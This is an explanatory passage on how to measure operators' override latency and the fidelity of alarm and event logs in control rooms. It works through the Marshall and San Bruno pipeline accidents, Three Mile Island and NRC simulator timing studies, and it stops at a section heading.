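# Human override latency and audit fidelity under operational stress in control rooms: how to measure them

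## Override latency and audit fidelity: what is measured

In a control room, a small crew monitors and runs a large technical system, such as a power station, refinery, pipeline or electricity grid. Screens show pressures, temperatures, flows and valve positions, alarms flag abnormal values, and automatic controls do most of the routine work. An override is a human action that replaces what the system is doing, such as tripping a reactor by hand, closing a valve or stopping an automatic function that is doing the wrong thing. An override has to be fast enough to come before the harm, and investigators need a record of it to establish later who did what and when, so that the plant can correct whatever went wrong.

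Override latency is the time from the first cue that intervention is needed until the system shows the effect of the operator's command. Audit fidelity is how closely the stored record matches what happened. Few people in control rooms use either term. They call latency "response time" or "time required", and they call the record the "alarm journal", "event log" or "sequence-of-events record". Emerson's *DeltaV Sequence of Events* (2022), a white paper on the company's own control system, describes a typical arrangement in which controllers send event messages to one designated workstation, which stores them in an event journal with the other alarms and events.

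The term "operator response time" is used in two ways. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes widely used guidance on alarms. Its *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required, which is an allowance set by the plant's equipment. Many engineers use the same term for the time an operator actually takes. A plant that reports an operator response time of ten minutes may therefore mean either the time available or the time taken.

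### From fault to effect

An override's timeline has seven points: fault, first cue, detection, diagnosis, decision, command and effect. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, shorten the operator's part to "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". In their computer model of a chemical plant, they closed the refrigerant valve on a condenser (the fault), and the gas leaving a compressor began to heat up from 62°C. The alarm (the first cue) was set at 80°C, and the compressor's design limit was 120°C. In a real plant, the operator would have to notice the alarm, work out that the condenser had lost its cooling, choose a remedy and enter the command. The effect comes when the temperature stops rising.

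Cue delay is the time from the start of the fault until the first sign of it reaches the operator. If the temperature in this example rose at a steady rate, the alarm would sound after 18 of the 58 degrees between normal operation and the limit, with 31 percent of the time gone. Cue delay depends on sensors and alarm settings, so operator training cannot shorten it. Latency therefore starts at the cue, and a good test reports cue delay separately.

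The clock stops when the override takes effect because a command can fail. A valve may stick or take minutes to move. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes the same view in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire*, which includes checking that an action has worked in the time to implement it. The NRC timeline runs from the first indication of a fire (T0) through the end of diagnosis (T1) to the completed and confirmed action (T2). The fire may grow unnoticed before T0.

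Time required is the time a crew needs, after the cue, to diagnose the problem and complete the action. NRC's guidance on human reliability in fires includes the walk to the equipment in this time. Time required covers almost the same period as latency, but it is a planning figure rather than the time one crew took on one occasion.

The time available runs from the first cue until the action can no longer prevent the harm. The time margin is the time available minus the time required. Process safety time is longer because it runs from the failure itself to the hazardous event, assuming no protection acts. It therefore includes the delay before the first cue, the time available, and the final moments when an action would take effect too late.

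In practice engineers blur these two. Akintoye and Harrow quote the definition of process safety time from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, which starts at the failure. Their formula, however, starts at the alarm:

process safety time = (value at the hazardous event − value at the alarm set point) ÷ rate of change

For the compressor, this means 40 degrees divided by the rate of heating. The result is really an estimate of time available, and it errs on the safe side. The opposite mistake, counting from the failure and treating the answer as time available, is dangerous because it includes minutes before any alarm had sounded. Even when counted correctly, the time can be too short for a person to respond. In the three scenarios that Akintoye and Harrow describe in detail, it was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA guidance recommends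 for a safety alarm, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection there.

Nuclear analysts use another convention. In Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, the "system time window" runs from the reactor trip to the undesired end state. It includes the delay before the cue, the diagnosis time and the manipulation time. Anyone comparing figures across industries first has to check when each measurement starts.

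### Where the clock starts and stops

Measured override latency depends heavily on which event starts the clock, as a 2010 pipeline accident shows. On July 25 an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m., and three alarms appeared almost at once on an operator's screen in Edmonton, Canada. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the control room did not recognize the rupture until a utility worker telephoned at 11:17 the next morning. Staff had closed the remote valves by 11:18. The latency was 17 hours and 20 minutes if counted from the alarms, but one minute if counted from the telephone call.

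The longer figure is the override latency, because the alarms were signs of the rupture and reached the operator. The latency is not measured from a resident's 9:25 p.m. emergency call about the smell, because that call went to the county dispatcher, not to Enbridge.

A third possible figure is false. The operator stopped the pumps at Marshall within seconds of the alarms, as part of a shutdown planned beforehand. A program that paired each alarm with the operator's next command would report a latency of a few seconds for an override that nobody had yet considered. Anyone measuring latency therefore has to decide in advance which command counts as the override.

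On September 9 a Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. Gas fed the fire from both directions, and mechanics had to drive to the nearest valves and close them by hand. The clock times in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) give at least four latencies for the same response.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
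| Pipeline bursts, 6:11 p.m. | Second manual valve shut, 7:46 p.m. | 95 minutes |
| Pipeline bursts, 6:11 p.m. | Remote valves at Martin Station shut, 7:29 p.m. | 78 minutes |
| One operator knows which line has broken, 6:18 p.m. | Second manual valve shut, 7:46 p.m. | 88 minutes |
| Mechanics leave their yard, 7:06 p.m. | Second manual valve shut, 7:46 p.m. | 40 minutes |

The NTSB used the 95-minute figure and called the delay excessive. The definition of latency also gives 95 minutes, because the falling pressure reached the control system at 6:11 and the gas stopped only when valves on both sides of the break had closed. The other rows are still useful because they show where the time went. For example, 48 minutes passed between one operator's diagnosis and the mechanics' departure. The 6:18 entry is the weakest in the table because it relies on what the operator told investigators afterwards.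 It also records only one person's diagnosis. At 6:55, a colleague in the same control room still believed that a smaller distribution line had broken.

The starting point for timing a response was also disputed when the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), wrote new rules on shutoff valves. It had proposed to treat an unexpected pressure loss of 10 percent within 15 minutes as a rupture. Companies objected that power plants cause such drops every day when they start up, and one warned that false rupture alarms would make responses less urgent. In *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), PHMSA kept the threshold, let operators document a different one where their flows require it, and renamed the event a "notification of potential rupture". It noted that a significant time can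 pass between such a notification and confirmation of a rupture.

That distinction is sound, but the numerical limit covers only the time after the rupture is identified. According to PHMSA's *Valve Rule Fact Sheet*, operators must close the valves as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes of identifying the rupture. If the telephone call counts as identification at Marshall, Enbridge met that limit by closing the valves one minute later.

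### Noticing, acting and acting correctly

An operator acknowledges an alarm by pressing a key to mark it as seen. The keystroke leaves a clear time stamp, but it does not mark the end of the response. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes the industry definition of an alarm as the sign of a condition "requiring a timely response", and a keystroke changes nothing in the plant. At Marshall, the operator, a shift lead and a leak-detection analyst had all dealt with the leak alarm by 6:05 p.m., seven minutes after the rupture. But the analyst wrongly attributed it to a vapor bubble in the pipe, and the alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing.

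A fast override can also be wrong. NRC's fire guidance lists false alarms that could prompt harmful actions. In one example, a fire damages a cable and triggers a false alarm that a cooling-water pump has tripped, so the operator follows the procedure and locks out a healthy pump. In a more serious example, a false reading of high reactor pressure leads the crew to stop the pumps that cool the core, although NRC allows analysts to set that case aside because operators have a second pressure gauge to check. Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar error in 1979, when they cut back cooling water that the reactor needed. Latency is therefore meaningful only for correct overrides, because a crew could otherwise improve its average by acting hastily.

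### The five parts of audit fidelity

A record can fail in several ways, and they call for separate measurements.

- Completeness is the share of real events and actions that appear in the record.
- Timing is accurate when time-stamp error, the difference between recorded and true time, is small.
- Order is correct when the entries stand in the sequence in which the events occurred.
- Attribution is correct when the record names the right person, automatic function or AI system as the source of an action.
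- Content is correct when the entry describes the right event, with the right values.

Two of these have simple formulas:

completeness = real events and actions found in the record ÷ all real events and actions

time-stamp error = recorded time − true time

A positive error means the stamp is late. Both formulas need a reference outside the log, such as a second recorder, a video or a test script. Without one, a missing event cannot be detected. At San Bruno, for example, the control system did not capture the pressure drop in the main line upstream of the break, because the transmitter sat on a smaller branch line.

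Event order needs its own check because small timing errors can reverse two events that are close together. Dedicated recorders guard against this. Cyber Sciences' *Instruction Bulletin* describes one that timestamps events to the millisecond and gives each entry a sequence number and a note on clock quality. Each entry also records the event type and the input channel's number and state. These fields identify a circuit, so an investigator must use another source to find out who acted.

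In the Marshall accident, the pump station shut down automatically when the pipe burst, and the operator stopped it within the same few seconds. A log that recorded only "station stopped" could not show which came first or which action stopped the station. Records help operators as well as investigators. Enbridge did not require a written record of what one shift told the next, and a shift lead who came on duty that evening told the NTSB that nobody had mentioned the leak alarm to him.

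The five parts are better scored separately, because a log can be 99 percent complete and still lack the one command that matters.

### Operational stress

Operational stress covers conditions that load operators or equipment beyond routine levels. Operators are loaded by many simultaneous alarms, concurrent tasks or short staffing. Under NRC guidance on manual actions, no individual should have a workload that causes excessive physical or mental stress, or concurrent tasks that could prevent actions from being completed within the analyzed times. Load on equipment comes from failed displays, lost power, damaged instruments or memory that is filling up.

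Operator overload and loss of instrument data often occur together. In its *Stipulations of Fact* (2012), PG&E agreed that electrical work at its Milpitas terminal cut power to the control system at 4:18 p.m. on the day of the San Bruno accident. Data on pressures, flows and valve positions there disappeared. At 5:22 p.m. more than 60 alarms appeared within a few seconds. Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. If someone had timed the crew's reaction that afternoon, a slow result could have meant that people were overloaded or that they lacked data. Adding staff would mainly help with overload.

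### Why latency depends on the log

Investigators usually calculate latency by subtracting one time stamp from another, so errors in the stamps pass straight into the result:

measured latency = true latency + time-stamp error at the effect − time-stamp error at the cue

A constant error, such as a clock running a minute fast, cancels out when both timestamps come from the same clock, but may not when they come from different clocks. Suppose an override takes 120 seconds, but the system stamps the alarm 20 seconds late and another device stamps the valve closure 10 seconds early. The measured latency would be 90 seconds, 25% too short.

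After the San Bruno gas pipeline rupture, for example, NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010) said the first manual valve closed at about 7:20 p.m. *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture*, from CPUC, the California state regulator, gave about 7:20 and 7:40 for the two valves. NTSB later revised these times to 7:30 and 7:46. According to facts PG&E agreed to, the mechanics arrived at 7:20 and began turning the valves at 7:29, so the early account probably recorded their arrival as a closure. The correction increased the latency to the first manual closure from 69 minutes to 79.

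Missing entries distort the measurement more, and they bias it in one direction. *Videographic Recorder*, the manual for an industrial recorder, states that new entries overwrite the oldest when the alarm log is full. The Cyber Sciences device holds 8,192 events, so if 10,000 occurred before anyone copied the log, it could retain at most 82 percent. When a log overwrites its oldest entries, the first cue may be among those lost. An analyst who starts from the earliest surviving alarm will then report a latency that is too short, even though the flood of events may have slowed the operator.

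## Early alarm-timing studies and Three Mile Island, to 1979

By the late 1960s, A. E. Green and colleagues at the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) were timing operators in control rooms with a device called HORATIO (Human Operator Response Analyzer and Timer for Infrequent Occurrences). They added its alarm lamp and reset button to the normal instruments. The lamp lit at random intervals, and HORATIO recorded how long the operator took to press the button. The average was about 2.5 seconds, according to *Measurements of Response Times of Human Operators in Control Rooms* (Rasmussen and Timmermann, 1971).

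Jens Rasmussen and P. Timmermann, at the Danish Atomic Energy Commission's research establishment at Risø, wanted comparable times for real alarms. Their equipment, HAMLET, recorded signals from the existing alarm system of DR3, a research reactor at Risø with about 80 alarm circuits, and added nothing to the operator's console. When a new alarm arrived, a lamp lit on a large panel and a bell rang. The operator pressed one button to silence the bell and another, 10 centimeters away, to put out the lamps of alarms that had since cleared. HAMLET printed the time of the bell and of each button press to a tenth of a second, and recorded which alarms were active a tenth of a second after each press.

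The preliminary results cover 1,142 bell alarms at 2.06 an hour, which implies about 23 days of operation. One or two alarms were active at 78 percent of the bell resets and more than four at 6 percent, so the response times mostly come from periods when few alarms were active.

### What the reset times measured

DR3's operators took 3.6 seconds on average to silence the bell. Their times followed a lognormal distribution, as the HORATIO times had. In such a distribution the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, so most responses are quick and a long tail of slow ones pulls the mean above the median:

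median = mean × e^(−σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The mean alone is a poor guide to the slow responses, which matter most for safety. With a mean of 3.6 seconds and a σ of 0.5, one response in twenty would take longer than about 7 seconds. With a σ of 1, the figure would be about 11 seconds. (Both values of σ are only illustrations.)

The comparison between the two countries is unreliable. Rasmussen and Timmermann gave the HORATIO mean as about 2.5 seconds in their introduction, but in their discussion they compared their own 3.6 seconds with a mean of 1 second "found elsewhere". They suggested that the difference might be due to the distance of the buttons or to the HORATIO lamp having special significance for the operators. Neither explanation implies that Danish operators were slower to react to a plant fault.

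The times from silencing the bell to pressing the second button, which reset the panel, did not fit a lognormal distribution because many were very long. Operators explained that they did not reset some alarms right away when they knew the condition would last for some time. A long interval could therefore mean that the operator had understood the alarm and had no reason to press the button.

Neither device measured how long operators took to diagnose a fault. The HORATIO lamp had one meaning and one correct response. At DR3, operators pressed the same button to silence the bell whatever had gone wrong. Their response time did not seem to depend on which alarms were active, though the researchers thought it might depend on how tired the operator was. On the override timeline, a bell reset covers only the step from first cue to detection, plus the hand movement. Designers therefore cannot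 estimate how long a crew will take to find a leak by adding a safety factor to 3.6 seconds.

### Three overrides at Three Mile Island

An accident in Pennsylvania eight years later showed how large the missing part could be. Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lost its normal supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. The turbine and reactor shut down. A relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, opened and then stuck, letting cooling water escape. The crew could stop the leak from the control room by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

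Three of the crew's overrides have usable times.

| Override | Time after start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back the emergency cooling water | About 2 minutes | Wrong, because the reactor was losing water |
| Open the emergency feedwater valves | 8 minutes | Correct |
| Close the block valve | 142 minutes | Correct, but too late to prevent serious damage |

The operators' fastest override also did the most harm. When the reactor pressure fell, pumps automatically started injecting water, but the operators cut the net flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to about 25 for most of the next hour and a half. In a draft report on human factors, NRC (1979) cited technical analysis that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had let the injection continue.

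The crew also took eight minutes to find the feedwater valves, which someone had left closed before the accident. The delay occurred because the control room had no direct display of emergency feedwater flow and a maintenance tag covered the valves' position lights. The closed valves did not directly cause the accident, but the NRC thought that finding them might have distracted the crew from the leak. The layout of the same panel caused another error at about 90 minutes, when an operator tried to add water to steam generator A but worked the valve for generator B. Generator A boiled dry. A log of valve movements would record that command accurately but would not show that the operator had meant to add water to generator A.

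For the block valve, the latency can be compared with the time available. Staff of the President's Commission, which investigated the accident, judged that closing the valve as late as 100 minutes could have prevented serious damage. Taking 100 minutes as the time available and the observed 142 minutes as the time required, the margin is:

(100 − 142) ÷ 142 = −30 percent

Both times run from the start of the accident. Strictly, they should run from the first cue, but the correction is small because the reactor pressure had fallen far enough to start the emergency pumps within about two minutes.

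The 100-minute limit fits the physical sequence in NRC's *Reactor Primary System Behavior from Four to Twenty Hundred March 28, 1979*. At 100 minutes the operators stopped the last of the main coolant pumps because they were vibrating. Until then the pumps had kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core. Once they stopped, the steam separated from the water, and within about 20 minutes the water level fell from roughly the top of the core to less than half its height. By NRC's estimate, the hottest fuel rods passed 3,500°F about 35 minutes after the pumps stopped, a few minutes before anyone closed the block valve.

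The 100 minutes also depended on the crew's other actions. The core could have survived the leak for longer with the emergency cooling water at full flow. The time available is therefore not always fixed by the plant, because one wrong override can leave less time for the next.

### Why the leak took so long to find

The first misleading indication came 13 seconds into the accident, when a red light for the relief valve went out and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. That signal had ended, but the valve was still open. The original control room had no such light, and the plant added one only after the relief valve failed open in March 1978. NRC noted that the design broke a US military standard, under which a light going out must not signify that an operation is complete. An audit log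 fed by the same signal would timestamp the signal change accurately but wrongly record it as the valve closing.

Water from the relief valve ran into a drain tank, so a full tank was a sign of the leak. But another valve had been leaking into the same tank since fall 1978, and operators were pumping it out about once a shift. The tank's instruments were behind the main panel, a walk of about 50 feet, and showed only current values, not trends. An operator checked them between 10 and 15 minutes into the accident and found the tank full. At about 15 minutes the tank's safety disc burst, and a supervisor who then checked the panel saw that the tank was empty. The crew worked out that the disc had burst but wrongly blamed the old leak and a brief opening of the relief valve.

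The operators similarly misread the temperature of the relief valve's discharge pipe. The pipe had been at about 180°F for months because of the leaking valve next to it. They apparently believed that a relief valve stuck open would push the reading above 500°F, but the highest it could reach was close to 300°F. At about 25 minutes they saw 285°F, which was near that maximum, and took it for leftover heat from a momentary opening.

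The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had learned to treat that level as a measure of all the water in the reactor system, and they were under strong instructions not to let the pressurizer fill completely. The emergency procedure for a leak listed low pressure together with a low level as the symptoms. During the accident the pressure fell but the level rose, so the symptoms did not match the procedure. The plant had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor itself.

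A shift supervisor who had just arrived recognized the leak. The discharge temperature was 229°F, lower than the reading the crew had already dismissed, but the supervisor noticed that it was about 25 degrees hotter than the pipe from the neighboring valve. The NRC's text puts this moment almost two hours into the accident, while its reference note cites an entry at 2 hours 18 minutes. Diagnosis took up most of the latency in either case, with closure following more than 20 minutes later by the first time and a few minutes later by the second.

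The newcomer's success is good evidence that the control room had enough information to find the leak. It also supports an explanation in the Essex Corporation's study of the accident, which the NRC drew on. Essex argued that recent experience had conditioned the operators to see the high temperature as normal, which is why people new to the problem made several of the key decisions. Lack of ability does not explain the delay, since the shift supervisor on duty had the highest score of all the plant's operators on the latest requalification examination, and the two control room operators with available scores were in the upper half.

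The accident is weaker evidence about the effect of stress. The control room had more than 750 alarms, not ranked by importance, and about 100 went off in the first few minutes. But the crew also faced false indications, a poor procedure and wrong training, and nobody can say how many of the 142 minutes were due to each. Essex thought the operators came under increasing stress, but found no indication that stress directly caused their wrong actions. Separating these influences requires observing many crews facing the same fault, which is one reason the accident prompted so much simulator research.

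### What the instruments recorded

Investigators had several records of the accident, and each had a different weakness.

| Record | What it held | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reactimeter, an electronic data recorder | 24 channels, sampled every 3 seconds | Few channels, and a clock that disagreed with the plant computer's |
| Alarm printer | Alarms, their clearance, and starts and stops of major equipment | One line every 4 seconds |
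| Utility printer | Values and trends that operators requested | Depended largely on what someone had asked for |
| Strip charts | Continuous pen traces of pressures and temperatures | Times good only to about 3 minutes |

The reactimeter gave the best timing of these, and it was there by chance. It sampled every three seconds, which adds almost no uncertainty to a latency measured in minutes. But its 24 channels could cover only a small part of the plant, and nothing directly recorded the position of the relief valve or the block valve.

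The NRC therefore had to infer when the block valve closed. Its analysts compared changes of slope on the reactor building's pressure chart with the discharge-pipe temperature alarms on the alarm printer. They estimated 140 minutes, plus or minus one, which puts the usual figure of 142 minutes just outside their range. A two-minute discrepancy is trivial in a delay this long, but it would be a serious error for an override that had to happen within five minutes.

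The chart paper moved too slowly for precise timing. On a chart running at one inch an hour, three minutes take up a twentieth of an inch. Analysts could match a sudden change on one chart to a change on another within about a minute, but the speed of the chart drives was uncertain, and the next event with a reliable time could be several inches or feet of paper away.

This uncertainty also affected the order of events. According to the pressure chart, the reactor pressure stopped falling at 2 hours 12 minutes and then began to climb, eight minutes before the block valve closed. Even allowing for an error of three minutes in the chart and one minute in the valve time, the NRC found that the pressure began rising at least four minutes before the closure. Either something else had reversed the pressure, or one of the times was less accurate than the analysts supposed. This matters for measuring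 latency because the apparent effect came before the command.

The instruments also recorded different values. At 13 hours 28 minutes, the pressure chart showed 490 to 495 pounds per square inch, while the utility printer gave 445. By the time of the analysis, nobody could establish how accurately the chart recorders had been set that day.

There was no audio recording of the control room. Investigators could check the times of commands and equipment changes against machine records, but they had to rely on the crew's memories to learn their reasoning. For example, the NRC based its statement about the expected 500°F reading on a deposition from October 11, 1979, more than six months after the accident. That expectation is central to the explanation of the delay, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the temperatures themselves.

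### Two clocks running at different rates

One instrument at Three Mile Island sent the same signal to both the reactimeter and the utility printer. By matching the two copies, NRC could compare the clocks of the two systems. At the start of the accident they stamped the same moment 03:59:33 and 04:00:36, a gap of 63 seconds. In the afternoon the stamps were 14:36:20 and 14:38:14, a gap of 114 seconds. The gap had grown by 51 seconds in about 10.6 hours:

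drift = (114 − 63) ÷ 10.6 ≈ 4.8 seconds an hour

If the drift was steady, the gap after *t* hours was 63 + 4.8*t* seconds. An analyst who took the start of an event from one system and the end from the other, without correcting for the clocks, would make the following errors:

- For the feedwater valves at 8 minutes, the gap was about 64 seconds, or 13 percent of the latency.
- For the block valve at 142 minutes, it was about 74 seconds, or less than 1 percent.

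The result would be too long or too short depending on which system supplied which time. If the analyst subtracted the initial 63 seconds throughout, the error would nearly disappear at 8 minutes but would still be 11 seconds at 142 minutes and 51 seconds by the afternoon. One comparison at the start of a test can show that two clocks disagree, but measuring drift takes at least two comparisons, well separated in time.

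The drift is less certain than the initial gap because NRC extrapolated the afternoon times, which it marked with question marks. If the later gap were off by up to 10 seconds in either direction, the drift would be between 3.9 and 5.8 seconds an hour. The comparison also can't establish which clock was right, because neither system had the kind of outside time reference that later recorder standards would require.

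### The alarm printer's backlog

The alarm printer at Three Mile Island could type 15 lines a minute, but alarms arrived much faster than that early in the accident, and the computer could not print the most important ones first. According to the NRC, the printer was at one point more than two hours behind, almost as long as the relief valve stood open. A late line with a correct time stamp can still help an investigator, but the NRC judged that the backlog made the computer nearly useless to the crew for diagnosis.

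An operator could bring the printer up to date, but only by erasing every alarm still waiting to print, which would leave those alarms out of the printed record. The NRC described this as something the computer allowed, which does not prove that anyone did it on March 28.

The operators at Three Mile Island could have silenced the alarm horn by acknowledging the alarms, but they would then have lost track of which alarms had come in and which had cleared. So they left the alarms unacknowledged for some time and worked through the noise. If HAMLET had been timing their button presses, it would have recorded no response during the minutes when they were cutting back the cooling water and opening the feedwater valves.

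## Simulator timings and the first time rules, 1980 to 1994

In the late 1970s the NRC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study how operators respond to nuclear accidents. *Safety Related Operator Action*, by Bott and Haas, reported "virtually no objective data base" on operators' behavior in severe accidents. Analysts were borrowing figures from aviation and military work or relying on expert opinion. Data were lacking because serious accidents were too rare to provide statistics and human responses under severe stress were very hard to measure. Designers had also automated most of the urgent safety actions, so they had studied the reliability of equipment rather than people. NRC's *Item I.A.4.2* records that the action plan that followed Three Mile Island called for research to collect data on operator performance. Oak Ridge began its program of simulator exercises in March 1980.

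### When a designer could rely on an operator

The NRC wanted the data for a draft standard, ANSI N660, which a group at the American Nuclear Society (ANS) had been writing since 1973. The standard would define when designers could leave a safety action to an operator and when they had to automate it. The first draft followed the "ten-minute rule", under which a plant must not depend on its operators for the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas found no written basis for the ten minutes and noted that other figures were often used. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, objected to the draft. The commission wanted more automation and suggested margins of up to an hour.

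Later drafts replaced the single figure with two tests. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes the version that Oak Ridge set out to check. Time Test 1 is a waiting period that starts at the first alarm. Operators may act during this period, but the design must not depend on their doing so. The period gives a crew time to recover from the initial shock, check that the automatic protection has worked, diagnose the fault and plan a response. Its length varies with the class of event.

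| Class of event | Example | Time Test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent (Condition II) | Turbine trip | 5 minutes |
| Infrequent (Condition III) | Loss of all off-site power | 10 minutes |
| Limiting fault (Condition IV) | Major loss of cooling water | 20 minutes |

Time Test 2 is the time allowed for carrying out the action. It gives the operator 45 seconds to move each control and check that the command has worked, plus a fixed allowance for reading the instruments and planning, which is one minute for moderately frequent events. The designer may leave out the fixed allowance for the first series of actions because Time Test 1 already covers it.

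Suppose a fault would push a plant past a design limit after 12 minutes. The first alarm sounds after one minute, and the safety system needs two minutes to take effect once someone has started it. That leaves nine minutes of time available. If the operator has to move four controls, the two tests require:

- 5 + (4 × 0.75) = 8 minutes for a moderately frequent event, so the designer may rely on the operator
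- 10 + (4 × 0.75) = 13 minutes for an infrequent event, so the designer must automate the action or change the system

The crew, the alarm and the controls are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on the class of the event. The draft gave more time for severe events on the assumption that operators would be under more stress and less familiar with what they saw. Timing crews on events of different classes could partly test that assumption.

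The draft covered only actions that a plant's safety analysis required and the time needed to do them correctly. It did not address the harm from wrong actions, such as the early cutback of cooling water, the most damaging override at Three Mile Island.

### Ten faults and 24 teams

The Oak Ridge study used a simulator that was a full-scale copy of the control room of a 1,100-megawatt boiling-water reactor. Twenty-four teams took part during their regular retraining. Twelve came from utility A, whose control room the simulator copied, nine from utility B and three from utility C. Most teams had four members, nearly all of them licensed operators. The utilities had put the teams together for the course, so they were not standing crews, although most members had worked together before.

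Over four days the teams faced ten faults, mixed in with other exercises. Nobody told them which fault was coming, and the instructor stayed at the console without helping. Each utility supplied its own written procedures, under which operators were expected to know the immediate steps by heart.

A program on the simulator's computer recorded the exercises. It read the switch positions every quarter of a second and the rest of the control room every second, and whenever something changed it saved the state of every light, meter, switch and knob. The plant's own recorders at Three Mile Island captured far less. But the simulator recordings held only the state of the equipment, so they could not show who had moved a switch or when the team had understood the fault. Beare and colleagues assigned an observer to note when the team understood it, but gave up because no one could reliably follow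 four people acting at once.

The clock for response time started at the first cue and stopped at the first significant correct action. This time is shorter than override latency because it ends at a command rather than at the command's effect, and several more commands may still be needed. For two of the faults, the failed feedwater controller and the loss of condenser vacuum, the clock started at the fault itself because many teams acted before any alarm.

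The 95th percentile in the results below is the time within which 95 percent of teams would act, according to a curve fitted to the data. The ANS group had recommended basing the limits on this percentile.

| Fault | Class | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) | Time Test 1 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater controller fails | Moderately frequent | 12 | 69 | 300 |
| Shutdown cooling lost | Moderately frequent | 7 | 57 | 300 |
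| Feedwater pump trips | Moderately frequent | 10 | 55 | 300 |
| Turbine trips | Moderately frequent | 17 | 54 | 300 |
| Condenser tube leaks | Moderately frequent | 75 | 322 | 300 |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | Moderately frequent | 112 | 297 | 300 |
| Condenser vacuum lost | Moderately frequent | 185 | 387 | 300 |
| Off-site power lost | Infrequent | 12 | 55 | 600 |
| Relief valve fails open | Infrequent | 89 | 350 | 600 |
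| Fuel damaged | Limiting fault | 7 | 22 | 1,200 |

The times for eight of the ten faults were within the draft limits, one by only three seconds. The condenser leak exceeded its limit by 22 seconds, mainly because the team had to check several instruments to find which of four condensers was leaking. The loss of vacuum exceeded its limit by 87 seconds. The first sign of it was a slow fall in a digital reading of the generator's output, and nobody knows how much of the time passed before each team noticed.

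The times did not follow the severity classes. The limiting fault had one of the two shortest medians, and the slowest fault belonged to the mildest class. Beare and colleagues thought the clarity of the signal and the simplicity of the response explained the times better. A turbine trip has an unmistakable alarm and a well-rehearsed response. When the relief valve failed, an operator had to leave the main panel and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve was open. A designer could shorten that delay by moving the instrument, whatever the event's severity class.

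The results are a good reason to doubt that an event's class predicts diagnosis time. They are much weaker evidence that the limits for severe events were too long, because only three of the ten faults belonged to the two more severe classes. The seven-second median for the fuel-damage fault may include little diagnosis. That fault shut the reactor down automatically, and the teams' first actions dealt with the shutdown. A team could take those memorized steps without knowing that the fuel was damaged.

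### Differences between teams

Teams' response times to the same fault varied widely. When shutdown cooling failed, two teams acted within a second and another took a minute. A team's rank in one exercise was only weakly related to its rank in the next, so a single exercise would have been a poor guide to a team's speed. Teams with more total experience in power plants were somewhat faster.

The times describe groups rather than individuals, and the size of the group matters. If any member can make the first response, the chance that at least one of four is faster than the typical operator is:

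1 − (1/2)⁴ = 94 percent

The figure is 75 percent with two people. A single reactor normally had two or three operators in its control room, so these four-person teams may have responded faster than an ordinary shift would have.

Beare and colleagues also counted omissions. Teams missed 33 (5.4 percent) of the 614 control movements that the procedures specifically required, about ten times the general rate in the standard handbook of human error. The figure depends on the counting rule, because skipping one step with four switches counted as four errors, and some of the missed movements were minor housekeeping. The rate was 3.1 percent at utility A, 10.4 percent at B and zero at C.

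Fast teams did not make more omissions than slow ones, and five of the six fastest made none. When faults were compared instead of teams, however, the faults with the quickest responses tended to have the most omissions. Operators may have worked from memory on the quick faults and had time to open the procedure on the slow ones. This is only a guess, since nobody recorded when they consulted the procedures, and with eight faults the pattern could be chance.

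The researchers did not try to estimate a rate of wrong actions, because the number of possible wrong actions is almost unlimited. An exercise could therefore produce a fast time and a low omission rate even if a team had also done something harmful.

### Crews that expect trouble

Eight teams in the simulator responded to the failed feedwater controller before its alarm, which sounded about eight seconds after the fault. Beare and colleagues thought the teams were alert because operators in a simulator expect trouble at any minute, and that fewer operators would respond that early in a real plant.

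Simulator crews also know that nobody will be hurt. The workload and controls can be realistic, but the crews don't fear a real accident, and that difference probably matters most for the most severe events. One of the two reasons for the longer limits was that stress might slow operators down in severe accidents, and Beare and colleagues acknowledged that their data offered no evidence on this.

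Their reply was to calibrate the simulator against real plants. Researchers would time responses to the same kinds of fault in both settings and look for a steady relationship. If crews in real plants took, say, twice as long, an analyst could double the simulator times for events that had never happened in a plant. Bott and Haas had proposed this method after plant visits and a search of NRC files convinced them that enough records of real events existed.

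Memphis State University collected the field times. In 1983 another Oak Ridge report, *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, by Beare, Dorris and colleagues, made a preliminary comparison of the field and simulator times, using the time to the first correct manual action in both.

Calibration can correct for the alertness of simulator crews on ordinary faults, which happen often enough in real plants to provide data. But severe accidents are too rare to show whether the same correction holds for them. Field times also depend on plant records, and at Three Mile Island two of those records disagreed by more than a minute. Simulator times are therefore more useful for comparing faults, displays or procedures than for directly estimating how long a frightened crew will take.

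### From time limits to a simulated operator

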